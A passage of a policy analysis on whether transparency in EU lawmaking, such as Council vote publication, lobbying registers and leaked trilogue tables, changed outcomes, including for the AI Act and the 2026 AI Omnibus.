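The effect would probably be weaker, though, because the transcripts record what each person said, while a four-column document attributes positions to whole institutions. Committee members also share a goal, whereas Parliament and the Council are bargaining against each other and so have more reason to posture.

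The committee that drafts AI standards is a better match, since its members are experts discussing technical questions. If it published full transcripts, the experts might come better prepared but be less willing to contradict the chair. Publishing only summary minutes would reduce that risk.

### Openness in the Council

Research on the Council is closer to the subject but has weaker designs. Cross (2013), in *Striking a pose*, examined negotiators' opening positions. His findings suggest that these are more extreme when negotiators know that outsiders can observe them, and that openness therefore tends to polarise the talks.

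Publishing the four-column document would not necessarily have the same effect, because the three institutions' opening positions are already public when a trilogue starts and any posturing in them has already happened. The finding is more relevant to the Council's working parties, where governments first send in their comments. If Spain or Finland had known that everyone could read its remarks on the AI Omnibus the same day, it might have asked for more than it expected to get.

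Hagemann and Franchino tested their theory with Council records from 1999 to 2014 and 23 interviews. Over this period the Council published more about votes and governments' positions. The average time from proposal to adoption fell from 24 months in 1999–2004 to 17 months in 2009–2014, whereas it should have risen if openness caused gridlock. Governments also became more willing to disagree on the record. The share of laws with at least one "no" vote or abstention rose from about 16% in the first four years to almost 35% in the last four.

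None of the interviewees thought that public records had generally made it harder to agree, but several said that unanimity could be harder to reach on important policies.

The two researchers say this is not a test in the traditional sense, because too much else changed. The EU took in many new members and adopted a new treaty, and the institutions settled more laws at first reading, usually in trilogues. The faster pace could therefore be partly due to secrecy in the trilogues rather than openness in the Council. Their evidence casts doubt on the claim that publishing records paralyses the Council, but it doesn't show that publishing them speeds up the Council's work.

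They also studied records of votes and formal positions, most of which commit a government only after it has made up its mind. A table of offers that are still being negotiated is much more sensitive.

*The surprising effects of transparency on the EU legislative process* (Novak, 2014) draws on nearly 70 interviews with Council insiders, some of whom remembered when the Council did not yet publish its votes. Several insiders told Novak that openness "has not changed anything". On 23 September 2013, for example, agriculture ministers met on camera to discuss farm subsidy reform. After a lunch break, the presidency announced a compromise without saying who had given up what.

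Novak thinks the openness rules mostly failed to reach the bargaining, even though this evidence seems to show that cameras push it elsewhere. Ministers were already striking their deals in small groups when the whole meeting was closed. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, an unfinished paper on Council lunches, similarly describes them as a place to discuss controversial topics frankly, sometimes including legislation.

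Novak found two cases in which publicity led the Council to hide information. Council staff avoided recording governments' positions in the minutes because the minutes were public, and the Council did not publish votes on proposals it rejected. The first case should worry anyone who relies on document requests, because officials can respond to a stronger right to see records by writing less in them.

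Her interviews also contain some of the best evidence that openness can change a decision. Before the Council published votes, its presidency sometimes asked governments that opposed a law to keep quiet. It could then announce a majority even though enough governments opposed the law to block it. Publishing the votes ended this practice.

In another case, from 2011–2012, France wanted to extend an EU food programme for poor people, but Germany and its allies had enough votes to block the extension. According to the people Novak interviewed, French negotiators used the public's view of Germany as indifferent to the poor, and the German minister gave way.

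The French negotiators had other arguments too, so publicity may not have decided the matter. But the case shows that publicity is effective when a negotiator can use it against somebody else. Companies can also try to use publicity this way, which may be why OpenAI published its letter to California's governor before he signed SB 53.

Novak and Hillebrandt, in *Analysing the trade-off between transparency and efficiency*, examined interviews and the Council's replies to document requests. They reject the idea that every gain in openness reduces efficiency. That seems right as a summary of the Council research, which contains examples of posturing, useful pressure and no effect.

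### Lobbying rules and public trust

It is harder to tell whether registers change how lobbyists behave, because there is usually little to measure before a disclosure rule takes effect. The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying has kept growing since the rules became stricter in 2021, but nobody knows what companies would have spent under the old rules.

The same problem arises if lobbyists move to people the rules don't cover. Since December 2024, all Commission managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. If a company responded by talking to the managers' staff instead, the published list would get shorter and lobbying would appear to have declined. A researcher could check for this by requesting the staff's emails with a few companies from before and after the change, though the Commission deletes unregistered emails after six months.

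Showing that disclosure increases public trust requires a different kind of evidence. The EU courts have said that people have more confidence in the EU institutions when they can see different views debated openly. This is plausible, but the courts stated it as a principle without measuring it. Hagemann and Franchino cite research linking better information to higher election turnout, but turnout doesn't measure trust, since people also vote when they are angry.

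Disclosure can also reduce trust for good reasons. Someone who learns that the Commission copied a secrecy clause from a lobby group's paper will probably trust the Commission less, and may be right to. Disclosure is therefore better judged by whether it helps people tell a well-made rule from a badly made one than by whether it raises trust.

### The AI cases in sequence

A disclosure can have directly changed an AI law only if it came out before the decision, someone with the power to change the text used it, and the text then changed. Even a disclosure that meets all three conditions may not have caused the change.

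| Disclosure | In time? | Did a decision-maker use it? | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper on the AI Act, June 2023 | Yes, almost six months before the deal | Unclear | The lighter treatment of general-purpose models largely survived |
| Leaked AI Omnibus table and Council note, April 2026 | Yes, about three weeks before the deal | Unclear | At least three points moved towards Parliament |
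| Official tables for the last two AI Omnibus trilogues, July 2026 or later | No | Too late | Already final |
| Investigation of the data-centre clause, 2026 | No, two years late | Yes, 35 members of Parliament | The clause was still the subject of a complaint in September 2026 |

OpenAI's paper looks like the ideal case except for the timing of its disclosure. *TIME*'s article about the paper appeared six days after Parliament had adopted its position without the amendment that OpenAI wanted removed. The article came well before the final deal but slightly too late for the decision it was mostly about. To bring the amendment back, Parliament's negotiators would have had to go beyond the position they had just received.

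The text did not visibly move back on OpenAI's main concern. The final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models instead of treating them all as high-risk. In the meantime, France, Germany and Italy had pushed for even lighter rules. The article may have helped Parliament resist them, in which case its effect was to prevent a change. Testing this would require a record of someone using the article in the talks, such as a briefing for the rapporteurs or a message between political groups.

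The AI Omnibus leaks fit the theory better. While the talks were still going on, the Council's leaked note of 17 April showed which concessions the presidency was considering. Three things then went at least partly Parliament's way:

- The deal on machinery came close to the most generous of the presidency's four fallback options.
- The Commission would limit some requirements through delegated acts, which Parliament can block, instead of the implementing acts that the presidency had wanted.
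- The deadline for marking AI-generated content ended up closer to Parliament's date than to the Council's.

Governments fear this outcome when their fallback positions leak, but it is weak evidence that the leak harmed them. The three points come from a very long table and are not a random sample, so the Council may have won just as much elsewhere. The presidency had also drawn up its fallback options because it expected to need them. And the Council was in a hurry, since the high-risk duties it wanted to postpone were due to apply from August.

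The second trilogue collapsed after 12 hours, which could be a sign of posturing. But the negotiators reached a deal nine days later, so if the leak made agreement harder, the effect was brief.

Now that Parliament has released the later tables, researchers could compare the rows still open on 17 April where the note revealed a fallback with those where it did not. If the Council conceded much more on the first group, the leak would be a more convincing explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a presidency prepares fallbacks for the points on which it already expects to concede.

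Disclosure most clearly had no effect on the rules when papers came out too late, as with the official tables for the last two AI Omnibus trilogues and the last of the trade department's papers on the AI Act.

The data-centre clause is a more discouraging example. Legal scholars and members of Parliament did respond to the disclosure, but by then the regulation had been in place for two years, and amending it would have been much harder than deleting a paragraph from a draft.

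Publicity may have had more effect on who writes the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that industry dominated the standards committee, and two months later a survey began that the Commission now cites as proof that the committee is balanced. The committee may not have changed much, but the Commission now has a public claim to defend, and campaigners can ask it for the figures.
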